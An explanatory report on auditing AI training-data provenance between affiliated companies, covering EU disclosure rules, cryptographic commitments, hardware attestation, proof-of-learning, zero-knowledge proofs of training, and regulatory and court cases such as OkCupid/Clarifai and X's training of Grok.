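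The logs Anthropic describes are good evidence that someone collected Claude's answers, but they don't show which models were trained on them. If some of those answers were used to train Kimi K2.5, which the post doesn't establish, then Composer 2 would contain traces of Claude that Cursor might not know about. Company A would have similar logs if Company B had queried its model, but no reason to publish them.

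### What the EU template asks about synthetic data

Section 2.5 of the EU's template covers data that the provider created, or had someone create, for training "directly on the outputs of another AI model". This includes distillation and feedback from AI models, but not using AI to clean or enrich existing data. The provider states whether it used such data, in which modalities, and which general-purpose models on the market generated it, with links to their summaries where available. A developer that had secretly distilled Claude would therefore have to admit it by naming Claude.

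For models that aren't on the market, including the provider's own, the European Commission asks for "information" about the model. This includes a general description of its training data, if known, as far as people may need it to exercise their rights and "to avoid circumvention of the disclosure obligations" in the rest of the template. The clause seems to cover almost exactly the case where A trains a private model on its messages and B trains only on that model's output. The people who wrote the messages have rights under data protection law, so B should at least disclose that the model's training data included private messages.

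But B's duty depends on how the text came about.

| Arrangement | Section | What B has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| A generates the text for B with its private model | 2.5 | Information about the model, including a general description of its training data if B knows it |
| A generates the text for its own use and later gives it to B | Arguably 2.2.2 | Private synthetic text, described in general terms |
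| A's model is on the EU market | 2.5 | The model's name and a link to A's summary, if there is one |
| A uses its model to correct the spelling in the messages, then sends them to B | 2.2.2 | Private text containing personal data |

The second arrangement is the easiest way to avoid the clause. Section 2.5 covers synthetic data made "by the provider or on their behalf", so B could argue that A made the text for A's own use. B would then have to describe only the text, not the data used to train the model that generated it. An auditor should ask A when it generated the text and who chose the prompts. If A generated it a week before delivery, in the format that B's engineers use, B's argument would be hard to believe.

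The words "if known" leave another gap. The common owner could have A deliver the text without telling B's staff what the model had trained on, and B could then truthfully omit the description. The template doesn't expressly require B to ask. Paraphrasing is also a borderline case. If A's model reworded every message, B might call the result synthetic or enriched data, though it would keep most of what people had written.

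Even if B follows the clause in full, the public may not learn A's name. The template requires names only for models on the market, so B could describe A's model as "an internal conversational model trained partly on private messages". Readers would then know that private messages had influenced B's model, but not whose they were. They would learn more if A released its model in the EU, because B would have to name that model and A's own summary would have to mention the social network.

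## Records and proofs made while a model is trained

An auditor could learn more from records that company B kept during training than from tests on the finished model. An unsigned data card is also a record, but its author can write it from memory and change it later. Cryptographic methods tie a record to particular files and, with more effort, to the training run.

### Committing to a dataset

A hash is a checksum designed to be very hard to forge. The widely used hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If B publishes a hash of its training data before training starts, it can't later pass off a cleaner dataset as the original.

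Suppose B's training data consists of four files. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters.

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 3fa1 |
| Code | 9c07 |
| Books | 52de |
| Company A's messages | b84e |

B joins the first two hashes and hashes the result, which gives 71c2. It does the same with the last two and gets e09d. It then joins and hashes 71c2 and e09d to get 0ab6, and publishes only that. This structure is a Merkle tree.

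If an auditor later asks whether the data included A's messages, B can prove that it did by handing over the messages and two hashes, 52de and 71c2. The auditor then takes three steps:

1. Hash the messages, which gives b84e.
2. Join 52de and b84e and hash the result, which gives e09d.
3. Join 71c2 and e09d and hash the result, which gives 0ab6, the published value.

The auditor learns nothing about the other three files except some of their hashes. B could also enter each message in the tree separately. Proving that one message from a file of a million is in the tree would then take only 20 more hashes, or 640 bytes, because doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof.

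To show that a file is absent, B can reveal all four hashes. The auditor checks that they lead to 0ab6 and that the suspected file's hash isn't among them. If there were billions of entries, B could sort them by hash and reveal only the two adjacent entries that the missing hash would fall between, although the auditor would need some assurance that the whole list was sorted.

An absent hash proves only that those exact bytes weren't on the list, since even removing the time stamps from the messages would change every hash. Short messages also cause a privacy problem, because anyone who sees the list can hash a guess such as "Happy birthday, see you Saturday" and check whether the result is on it. B can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each message before hashing it, but then outsiders can't search for a message without B's help.

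A more serious problem is that B could commit to one list and train on another. Signed records, secure hardware and mathematical proofs are three ways to provide evidence that B trained on the list it committed to.

### Signed records

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and an AI bill of materials also lists datasets, base models and training settings. Its author can sign it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that it hasn't changed since. In-toto, an open framework for securing software production, adds a signed record of each step, including hashes of the input and output files.

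If B writes and signs its own bill of materials, the signature shows only that B stands by it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, give the job to a neutral platform that trains the model and observes the process:

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the settings, but can't run its own code on the platform.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and records the settings, the software versions and the computing resources used.
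3. It hashes the inputs and the outputs, including the finished model and the logs, and signs an in-toto record of them.
4. It puts this information into a bill of materials in a standard format and signs that too.

An auditor can check the signatures or upload a file to see whether its hash matches the record. An auditor with an identical copy of A's file could find a match even if B had trained on the file under a different name.

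Producing the record took less than 0.4 seconds on average in every experiment, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. This was about 3 percent of the total time for the shortest jobs and 0.2 percent for the longest. These were tiny jobs on a computer with a consumer graphics card, and larger files take longer to hash. At four bytes per token and one gigabyte per second, hashing 6 trillion tokens would take a little under seven hours, still a small fraction of the time needed to train on them.

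The platform's greater drawback is that it limits how developers can train models. A developer who could run arbitrary code on it could falsify the record, so the researchers allow only a few approved workflows, for classification and regression. The platform can't currently train a language model, and a company like B would probably want to use its own training software. The platform also checks that a dataset is in a valid format, but not whether its description is true. The researchers call their system a proof of concept and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a full version.

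Relying on signatures also means trusting whoever holds the signing key. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that someone who takes over a training cluster can produce a tampered model with valid signatures. Their example from ordinary software is LiteLLM, a library for connecting to language models. Early in 2026, attackers compromised its build system and published a release that stole users' passwords and keys. A compromised build system can still sign its output, because the output does come from that system. B's own engineers could tamper with a model in the same way.

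Signed records are more useful if somebody refuses files that lack them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that screens each dataset or model before a company uses it. The gate checks for signed claims about where the data came from, which code processed it and in what environment, then allows the file, blocks it or holds it for a person to examine. It would hold A's messages if they arrived without a signed history. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and B's managers could presumably override a gate that B runs itself.

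### Hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including from the people who operate it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what it ran. In outline, this works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for it.
2. When the training program starts, the chip hashes the program's code.
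3. The program hashes the training data as it reads it, and hashes the finished model at the end.
4. The chip signs a report containing all three hashes.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and checks that the code hash belongs to a program that the auditor has read.

The last check is essential, because a program could report the hash of one file and train on another. If the program works as claimed and the chip is secure, the auditor no longer has to trust B's staff. B can also use its own training software, as long as the auditor can inspect it.

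Several research systems apply this idea to AI. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe two of them, Atlas and Laminator. Atlas uses Intel's protected environments and records each step in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. Laminator produces signed cards about a model's training and behaviour. A third system, AICert, uses a security chip that measures the software as a computer starts up. It links the training settings, dataset hashes and finished weights in one proof, and supports fine-tuning in a fixed software package.

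Secure hardware can also keep the data private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four hospitals that want to train a diagnostic model together. Each sends encrypted patient records into the protected environment, and only the trained model and an attestation of which hospitals contributed come out. A and B could do the same with the messages. B's staff could not read them, but A's users might still not have agreed to the training.

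The hardware makes training more expensive, and how much depends on the workload. Allen and colleagues report high overhead for workloads that move a lot of data in and out of the protected area, and some of these workloads need specially adapted training methods. Developers also become dependent on particular chips. Security researchers have repeatedly found side channels, which let attackers infer secrets from information such as timing or memory use.

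In 2025, several research groups published physical attacks on the protected environments that the main processor manufacturers offer. Someone with physical access to a server could connect a cheap device between the processor and its memory, then read or manipulate data that was supposed to be secure. In some attacks, the researchers recovered keys used to sign attestations. With such a key, B could sign a report about a training run that never took place.

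Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against people who can open the machine. That may be acceptable for a bank renting servers from a large cloud company, because the cloud company has little reason to attack its own customer. It is a much bigger problem if B or its owner runs the servers, because the attestation is then supposed to protect the auditor from the people who can open them. It would be better to train the model in an independent data centre with controlled access.

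### Replaying parts of the training

An auditor without special hardware can check a developer's training records by repeating part of the training. Jia and co-authors proposed this in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. The auditor picks a checkpoint, trains from it on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

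The two will rarely be identical, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. A cleverhans blog post, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), sets the allowed difference at about a hundredth of the average difference between two models trained independently with the same data and settings.

Later researchers showed how to forge these records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes the main methods. A forger can start the fake history from supposedly random weights that are already close to the finished model, or create or reorder training examples so that each update moves the weights in a chosen direction. One group used forged records of small networks to support false claims about the networks' training data. In principle, B could train on the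 messages and then invent a history that ended in the same weights but listed only web pages.

Choi and colleagues designed a protocol to prevent this. The developer gives the auditor the training data in order, the code and settings, and the saved checkpoints. The developer doesn't get to choose the starting weights or the order of the data, because both depend on a number, called a seed, that comes from the data itself:

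s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data, ∘ joins strings together, and r is a random number the developer picks so it can run several experiments. Changing one character in any item changes the seed and the whole order. A forger who swaps the messages for web pages therefore gets a new random order that won't match the checkpoints.

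To check the recorded order of the training data, the auditor uses a kind of membership test. The test gives each item a memorisation score, which is the model's average loss on text kept out of training minus its loss on the item. If the average is 3.2 and the loss on a message is 3.0, the message's score is 0.2. An item's score tends to be highest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on it, and then to fade. The auditor can calculate scores for a small sample of the data and see whether they peak at the checkpoints the record implies.

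The researchers tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They simulated four kinds of false record.

| False record | How an auditor could notice |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one training run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the data listed before it |
| Includes invented checkpoints, made by averaging real ones | Memorisation doesn't peak where it should |
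| Lists data that the developer didn't use | Many of the listed items show no rise in memorisation |
| Leaves out data that the developer did use | The weights change more than expected, and retraining gives a different result |

B would be most likely to try the last one. The memorisation test can't detect it, because the auditor doesn't know which missing items to test. In the experiment, the researchers added unrecorded GitHub code equal to 5 percent of the data between two checkpoints. The weights changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining that part of the run confirmed the discrepancy.

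That was about 25 million tokens, close to the 30 million in A's file. But a run the size of Olmo 3's with a thousand checkpoints would have about 5.9 billion tokens between consecutive checkpoints, so the messages would make up only 0.5 percent of a segment if B put them all in one. An auditor who retrained ten random segments would have a 1 percent chance of including that segment. If B spread the messages over the whole run, each segment would have about 30,000 unrecorded tokens, and their effect would probably be too small to distinguish from rounding noise. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions can go undetected, and that the protocol therefore can't yet detect copyright violations.

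*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) presents a way to remove this noise so that replays match exactly. The developer calculates with extra precision, rounds the intermediate results and records some of the rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. Even one unrecorded message should then change the result of its segment. Spreading the messages over the run would become the worst strategy for B, because any segment the auditor replayed would reveal some of them. But if B hid them all in one segment and the auditor replayed ten of a thousand segments, B would still have a 99 percent chance of escaping detection.

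The tests in Choi and colleagues' protocol add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training if the auditor samples 1 percent of the data. Retraining segments takes additional computation and requires hardware similar to the developer's. B would also have to show the auditor its data, weights and code, and might agree to do so only in a secure facility. The protocol doesn't work for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's training, because the developer doesn't know all the data in advance.

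A promise not to train on a given dataset is even harder to verify. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists checking that a developer did not use a dataset as an open problem. A complete record of the training data would be enough to verify the promise, but the auditor would have to know that the record was complete.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, B could convince an auditor, for example, that it produced the model with a given hash by running a given program on the dataset with a given hash. The proof would reveal nothing else about the messages or the weights. B would turn every multiplication and addition in the training into mathematical constraints and generate a short proof that the training satisfied them all, which the auditor could check in a fraction of a second. Trust in the proof doesn't depend on who can open the server, as it does with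 an attestation from a chip.

A proof of training is difficult to produce because it takes so much computation. The first practical system, published in 2023, handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which was tested on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving one training step on 16 images took 22 minutes. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, regardless of the number of training steps. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a different network of about the same size.

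*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work for language models by proving only the training of a small LoRA add-on. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques. Their system proves how well the finished model predicts a text the auditor has chosen.

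| System | What the developer proves | Model tested | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each training step | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 15 to 22 minutes per step, depending on the version |
| zkDL | Each training step | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Each step of LoRA fine-tuning | Language models with small add-ons | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
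| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's loss on a chosen text | Language models, about 1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds per text |

These systems are far from being able to prove the training of a frontier model. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish the models' sizes, but BLOOM, released in 2022, has 17,600 times as many parameters as the networks used to test Kaizen and zkDL. Proving time also grows with the number of training steps. The GPT-2 run in Choi and colleagues' experiment took 18,000 steps. At 15 minutes per step, proving them all would take about six months, even if GPT-2 were as small as Kaizen's image classifier.

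Proving a fine-tuning run is more realistic. If each step covered 2,048 tokens, going through A's 30 million tokens once would take about 14,600 steps. At the speeds Akgül and colleagues report, B could make the proof in roughly three to five days. At the same speeds, a single machine would need at least 1,500 years to prove a run the size of Olmo 3's, not counting the extra work of training all the weights. The system also replaces some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove, which made the fine-tuned models 2 to 3 percent worse by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

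Liang and colleagues' system could help an auditor run membership tests, though it can't prove what data B used. B commits to its weights before the auditor chooses any messages, so it can't switch to a model that never trained on those messages. B then proves the model's loss on each message without revealing the weights. One test in the OLMo experiment needed 87 pairs of documents, or 174 texts. Proving the loss on that many texts would take a little over six hours for a model with 13 billion parameters. The researchers timed the main operations separately and added up the results, so a complete proof might take longer. The auditor would also have to check that B had committed to the model it actually sells.

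The proposal closest to the case of A and B is Sharma's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*. Sharma imagines a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. The bank can't publish the records to prove its case, because that could break data protection law. In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to the records it has authorised for use, and the company commits to its training data. An auditor can then check whether each training item is one of the authorised records, and whether the company trained correctly, without seeing the records.

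Checking one item takes 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes, so checking A's million messages would take 75 minutes and 20 gigabytes. Checking 6 billion documents on one machine would take about 312 days and 120 terabytes. The proof of training works only for linear and logistic regression so far. The protocol also uses one kind of commitment to prove the training and another to check the list, and doesn't yet prove that both refer to the same data. A dishonest company could therefore train on stolen records and submit innocent ones for the check.

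Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, point out that a developer can bias a model by picking the random seed, even with a flawless proof that it followed the training program exactly. They propose proving instead that the finished model is close to the best possible one. This works only for models whose training has a single best solution, which excludes language models.

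### A correct proof about a mislabelled file

Suppose A's staff export the million messages in a file named "Public forum posts 2025" and attach a data card stating that users agreed to AI training. B's staff believe the card and train the model in secure hardware. The chip signs a report containing the hashes of the program, the file (b84e) and the finished model. B also produces a zero-knowledge proof of the training.

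Every check succeeds, so the auditor can be almost certain that B trained on file b84e. The checks are far better evidence of this than any test on the finished model. But the auditor also reads that the file contains public forum posts, which is false. The hash identifies the file's bytes, which would be the same whether the text came from a public forum or from private conversations. Even if A had signed the data card, the signature would prove only that A made the claim.

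The same limit applies to more elaborate systems. In Akgül and colleagues' protocol, the developer can commit to the source and licence of each dataset and prove that it kept to a quota, such as using no private messages. But if A has labelled private messages as forum posts, B can train on them and still give that proof without lying.

An auditor could discover the error by opening the file, since private conversations usually don't look like forum posts. The contents wouldn't show where the file came from, so the auditor could also ask A to repeat the export. If A's database still held the same messages and the export software produced the same format, the new file would have the same hash, and A could hardly deny being the source.

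A's users might be able to help without A's cooperation. Allen and colleagues describe oracles, tools that can prove that a particular website sent a particular piece of text. In their example, a patient logs in to a hospital's website and passes a medical record to a company that trains AI models, with proof that the record came from the hospital. The hospital doesn't have to change its servers and may not know that this happened. Similarly, someone who wrote one of the messages on A's network could log in and pass it to the auditor, with proof that it came from A. The auditor would then look for that message in the file that B had committed to.

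This would be unusually good evidence of where the data came from, because it comes from outside the corporate group. The text might also have existed elsewhere, but that is much less likely for a distinctive message found among thousands of others from the same network.

### When both signers have the same owner

If A signs the file when it leaves and B signs it when it arrives, an auditor should treat the two signatures as little more evidence than one. The common owner can tell both companies to sign the same false label, and the same IT department may hold both keys. The signatures still have some value because they record what the companies claimed on a certain date, and a signed false statement is harder to explain away than a blank field on a data card.

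Independent signers would add much more if they observed each step themselves. A firm that only signed a finished file from A would confirm just the date and the hash, but one that watched A's staff run the export could also confirm which database the messages came from and whether they were private.

| Handover | Independent signer | What the signed record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Export from A's database | Audit firm present at the export | The database query, the number of messages, whether they were private, the file's hash |
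| Delivery to B | Audit firm or delivery service | Sender, recipient, date, the same hash |
| Cleaning | Neutral platform | Hash of the file before and after, the program used |
| Training | Neutral platform or secure chip | Hash of the cleaned file, hash of the model |

An auditor could follow the hashes from one row to the next. If the cleaning platform received a file whose hash wasn't on any delivery record, someone would have to explain where the file came from. This chain of hashes would link the data's route to the model's training, which neither a statistical test nor a signed bill of materials can do alone.

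But real chains branch and merge. A contractor might combine A's messages with nine other datasets, and B might use the result in three models. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA, a related standard for secure software production, can't properly represent this kind of history across several organisations. Companies also haven't agreed on what each should sign. In December 2023, researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset behind several image generators. They recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible, but no system connected the dataset to all those models.

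B could also leave the messages out of its records altogether. An auditor might notice in several ways:

- A's records show a delivery that doesn't appear in B's. This is probably the best chance, as long as someone independent keeps A's records.
- The amount of computing doesn't match the amount of data. If B reports fine-tuning on 14 million tokens but used enough computing for 44 million, 30 million tokens are unaccounted for. This wouldn't work for pre-training, where the messages would add only about 0.0005 percent.
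- An exact replay of one segment gives different weights.
- The finished model shows traces of the messages, or ranks a planted canary first, although neither appears in the records.

B could still train a second model in secret and release that one instead. To rule this out, the auditor has to check that the hash in the training record matches the model B uses. This is easy if B publishes the weights. If the model is a chatbot running on B's own servers, the auditor would need access to those servers or an attestation from the hardware that runs the chatbot.

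### What is in use today

Companies already sign a lot of ordinary software, but few have extended the practice to AI training. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that popular training services such as Google Colab, Amazon's SageMaker and Kaggle don't include built-in provenance records. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study of Hugging Face that found provenance information was often incomplete and rarely signed. Even for ordinary software, only about half the people in one survey knew what a bill of materials was.

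Secure hardware is further along. Allen and colleagues report that builders using trusted computing now assemble nearly half the blocks on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network. Manufacturers also sell AI chips with protected environments. But Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in April 2026 that hardware attestation didn't yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs. Organisations that pool medical data mostly rely on ordinary cloud security and contracts.

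Proofs of how a model was trained are still research projects. Some financial services use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they ran a particular model on particular data, but this takes far less work than proving how the model was trained.

A plain commitment is the easiest of these measures, and B could publish one before its next training run. No leading AI developer appears to do so, and neither the EU's template nor California's AB 2013 requires it. Regulators could require developers to deposit a hash of every dataset before training. If investigators later obtained a copy of A's file, they could check whether B had deposited its hash, though the deposited hashes wouldn't prove that B used only those datasets.

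## Investigations and court cases that traced data between companies

A regulator or court can obtain records that neither company has chosen to disclose, such as the email in which company B asked for the messages, the log of company A's export, and sworn answers from the people who arranged it. These records often contain direct evidence about how the data moved and whether the transfer was permitted.

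### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014, Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the facial recognition company Clarifai, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for data. Zeiler wrote that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), which cites court documents seen by Reuters.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, later investigated. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location information. OkCupid's president and chief technology officer were directly involved. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, but the companies had no business relationship and signed no formal agreement. Clarifai paid nothing, and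 OkCupid did not limit how Clarifai could use the photos.

An auditor who searched OkCupid's contracts and invoices would therefore have found no record of the transfer. The investments belonged to the founders, so they might not have appeared in the company's accounts either. To find a transfer like this, an auditor would have to ask executives about their personal holdings and ask engineers which large exports they had made and for whom.

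| Date | Event | Time since the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | OkCupid gives Clarifai the photos | |
| 2019 | The New York Times reports that Clarifai used them | About 5 years |
| March 2020 | The FTC demands documents from Match Group, OkCupid's parent company | 5 years 6 months |
| May 2022 | The FTC asks a federal court to enforce the demand | 7 years 8 months |
| 30 March 2026 | The FTC files its complaint and a settlement | 11 years 6 months |
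| 7 April 2026 | Clarifai certifies that it has deleted the data | 11 years 7 months |

The newspaper article started the investigation. The FTC alleges that when executives at Match and OkCupid learned the article was coming, they prepared a statement that denied giving Clarifai any help. OkCupid also told users who asked that it had not released their information to Clarifai. An auditor who relied on the company's written answer would have wrongly concluded that Clarifai had received no OkCupid user data from the company.

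Match gave the FTC some documents but withheld 136, according to Biometric Update's *Match.com wants FTC court proceedings over users’ biometric data privacy kept quiet*. Match cited attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential requests for legal advice, and a related rule that protects lawyers' preparations for a lawsuit. The National Law Review's *Could there be Trouble in Paradise for Match Group, Inc.?* (2022) quotes the FTC as complaining that Match was withholding "nearly every responsive internal communication". The FTC asked the court to order Match to hand over the documents or, failing that, to have a judge read them in private, according to Privacy World's *Following Court Win on BIPA Claims, FTC Ramps Up Investigation* (2022).

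Match then tried to seal the whole case and to argue under a pseudonym, but Judge Richard Leon refused to seal everything. Law360's *Match Group’s Discovery, Seal Motions Denied In FTC Enforcement Action* (2023) reports that a magistrate judge rejected another request for secrecy in 2023, along with Match's attempt to investigate the FTC's motives. The FTC eventually enforced its demand, which it says the companies had tried to obstruct.

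Privilege could cause the same difficulty with A and B if a shared legal department approved the transfer, because many of the most useful emails would have a lawyer among the recipients. But privilege protects communications, not the facts discussed in them, so B would still have to answer a direct question about whether A had delivered a file.

An OkCupid user in Illinois had meanwhile sued Clarifai under the state's biometric privacy law. The court dismissed the case in 2021 without deciding whether Clarifai had broken the law. The National Law Review reports that the judge found the court lacked jurisdiction because Clarifai had only two customers in Illinois, who had brought in seven cents of revenue.

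Match and OkCupid settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations. They paid no fine because, according to The Next Web, the FTC has no authority to impose one for this type of violation. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which needed a judge's signature to take effect, forbids the companies from misrepresenting how they handle OkCupid users' data. It lasts for 20 years and allows the FTC to demand sworn reports and documents on 14 days' notice. It does not forbid sharing photos with an AI company, as long as OkCupid is honest about it, and it does not cover Match's other dating sites, such as Tinder.

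The investigation produced strong evidence of the source, the route and the lack of permission. It produced weaker evidence that the photos were used in training, because the FTC's complaint describes their delivery but not how Clarifai trained its models. The best public evidence of training is Clarifai's statement to the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted any models trained on the data. This statement is probably reliable because it was an admission against Clarifai's own interest.

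### Why it mattered that Clarifai was not an affiliate

The FTC's case against OkCupid depended on its description of Clarifai as an "unrelated third party". OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners and other companies in its "family of businesses", and to share it when the law required. OkCupid had promised to tell users if it shared their information with anyone else, and to let them opt out. Clarifai fitted none of the permitted categories, so the FTC could argue that OkCupid had deceived its users.

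If Match had owned Clarifai, the policy would apparently have allowed the same transfer. The FTC could still have argued that the transfer was unfair, which the law also prohibits, but it would have had to build a different case. Likewise, if A's policy permits sharing within the corporate family, a US regulator that relies only on broken promises may have no claim against A, even though the messages are more private than dating photos. Ireland's regulator would still object, because it considers training on private communications unlawful regardless of who receives them.

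The founders' investment in Clarifai didn't make it part of the same corporate family. As with Cursor's data, whether the policy allowed the transfer depended on who owned each company that day.

Investigators can also use common ownership against the companies. The FTC treated OkCupid's operator and Match Group Americas as a "common enterprise" because they shared owners, officers, offices and services. OkCupid's operator had no lawyers of its own. Someone investigating A and B could look for the same signs that the two companies operate as one.

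### X's posts and Grok

In 2024 Elon Musk controlled both X and xAI, but they were separate companies. That summer, it became known that X's Irish company was using posts to train Grok, according to *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025) by the FDPIC, Switzerland's data protection commissioner.

After lengthy discussions with X about its use of European users' public posts, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court, using its power to seek an urgent order for the first time. On 8 August 2024, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X made the commitment permanent on 4 September, four months after it began processing the posts, and the court closed the case.

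The case also produced evidence that the posts were in Grok's training data. At the August hearing, the judge cited a letter as stating that the posts were already in use to train Grok, according to a transcript published by the Data Protection Commission (2024). This was apparently the first version of Grok, though the judge seemed unsure which version the letter meant. A statistical test could hardly have established the posts' use so quickly, but an auditor would still want to see the letter and the training records behind it.

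Because the case ended in an agreement, the court never decided whether the training was lawful. In its statements about the agreement, the regulator didn't mention deleting or retraining Grok. The commitment covers only the posts processed in those three months. By April 2025, xAI's European privacy notice again listed adults' public X posts as training data. heise online's *Suspected GDPR violations* reports that the advocacy group noyb had wanted more and complained to regulators in nine EU countries that X had not asked users for consent.

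xAI took over X in March 2025. heise described the deal as partly a way to simplify the legal position of training Grok on users' data. On 11 April the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced an inquiry into whether the training on European posts had been lawful and transparent. It identified xAI as Grok's developer and X's Irish company, by then called X Internet Unlimited Company, as the controller of the posts.

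The regulator could therefore still deal with the same company after the merger. In February 2026, two weeks after SpaceX acquired xAI, the Data Protection Commission (2026) addressed another inquiry to that Irish company. The inquiry concerns sexualised images made with Grok, not training data. An auditor can likewise keep asking about A's old deliveries after a change of owner, if A or its legal successor still has the records.

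The training inquiry is taking much longer than the court case. The law firm Arthur Cox's mid-2026 summary, *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*, lists it as ongoing. At the end of 2025 the regulator had 87 inquiries open, and it had issued only ten final decisions that year. An urgent application can stop a use of data within days, but an inquiry into exactly what happened may take years.

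### When a company's answers to a regulator are wrong

Even an official inquiry can receive false information. The same Irish regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros in 2025 over transfers of European users' data to China. TikTok had said during that inquiry that it did not store the data on servers there. It later reported discovering in February 2025 that some of the data was on Chinese servers, and the regulator opened a second inquiry, which appears in the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

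The case was about storage and access, not AI training, but B's lawyers could make a similar mistake in good faith. They might ask the data team whether B had received anything from A, and the team might not recognise a renamed file. An investigator should ask for system logs as well as a written answer, and find out who searched for the data and where they looked.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Data sometimes changes form as it moves between companies. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, asked to license content from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to build a legal search tool. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought training data from LegalEase, a contractor with access to Westlaw.

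LegalEase supplied Ross with about 25,000 "bulk memos", each containing a legal question with good and bad answers. LegalEase's lawyers wrote the questions using Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law in court decisions. LegalEase told them not to simply copy the headnotes. Ross trained its tool on the memos, so Westlaw's content reached the tool without Ross taking a file from Thomson Reuters.

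Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. To trace the content, the court compared the headnote, the question in the memo and the original court decision, which anyone may copy. If a question was closer to the headnote than to the decision, its writer had probably worked from the headnote. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying.

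This method would suit the case where a contractor rewrites A's messages for B. The auditor would need the contractor's instructions, the original messages and the rewritten text. Public posts on the same subjects could take the place of the court decisions as the other source the contractor might have used. Unusual details that the rewritten text shares only with the messages would point to A's file. Testing B's finished model would be much less informative, because the original wording might never have been in its training data.

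Ross had closed its service in early 2021, four years before the ruling, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. A federal appeals court heard the case in December 2025. The appeal is about whether the headnotes are original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair. It does not depend on how the content travelled from Westlaw to Ross, which the contractor's memos document well.

### Inspecting training data during a lawsuit

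In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Developers rarely hand over a copy of a training dataset, because the data is enormous and they consider its contents secret. The parties usually negotiate an inspection instead. The other side's lawyers and experts sign confidentiality agreements and search the data on a secure computer, often in a locked room without an internet connection or phones. They can take limited notes and may need permission to remove any results.

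The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles. OpenAI gave the newspaper's experts two virtual machines, which are isolated computers simulated in software, for searching the training data. By November 2024, the newspaper's experts and another publisher's had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI's engineers then erased the work saved on one of the machines.

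OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folder structure. The newspaper's lawyers told the court that without these they could not use the recovered files to work out where OpenAI had used the articles in building its models. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed it on a settings change that the publishers had requested.

Losing the folder names could hinder an auditor tracing A's messages more than losing some of the text. A folder called "company_A_export_July" would be evidence of how the messages reached B, whereas the same messages in an unnamed file would show only that B had them. The auditor should therefore ask for a complete list of files, with sizes, dates and hashes, before anyone starts to search.

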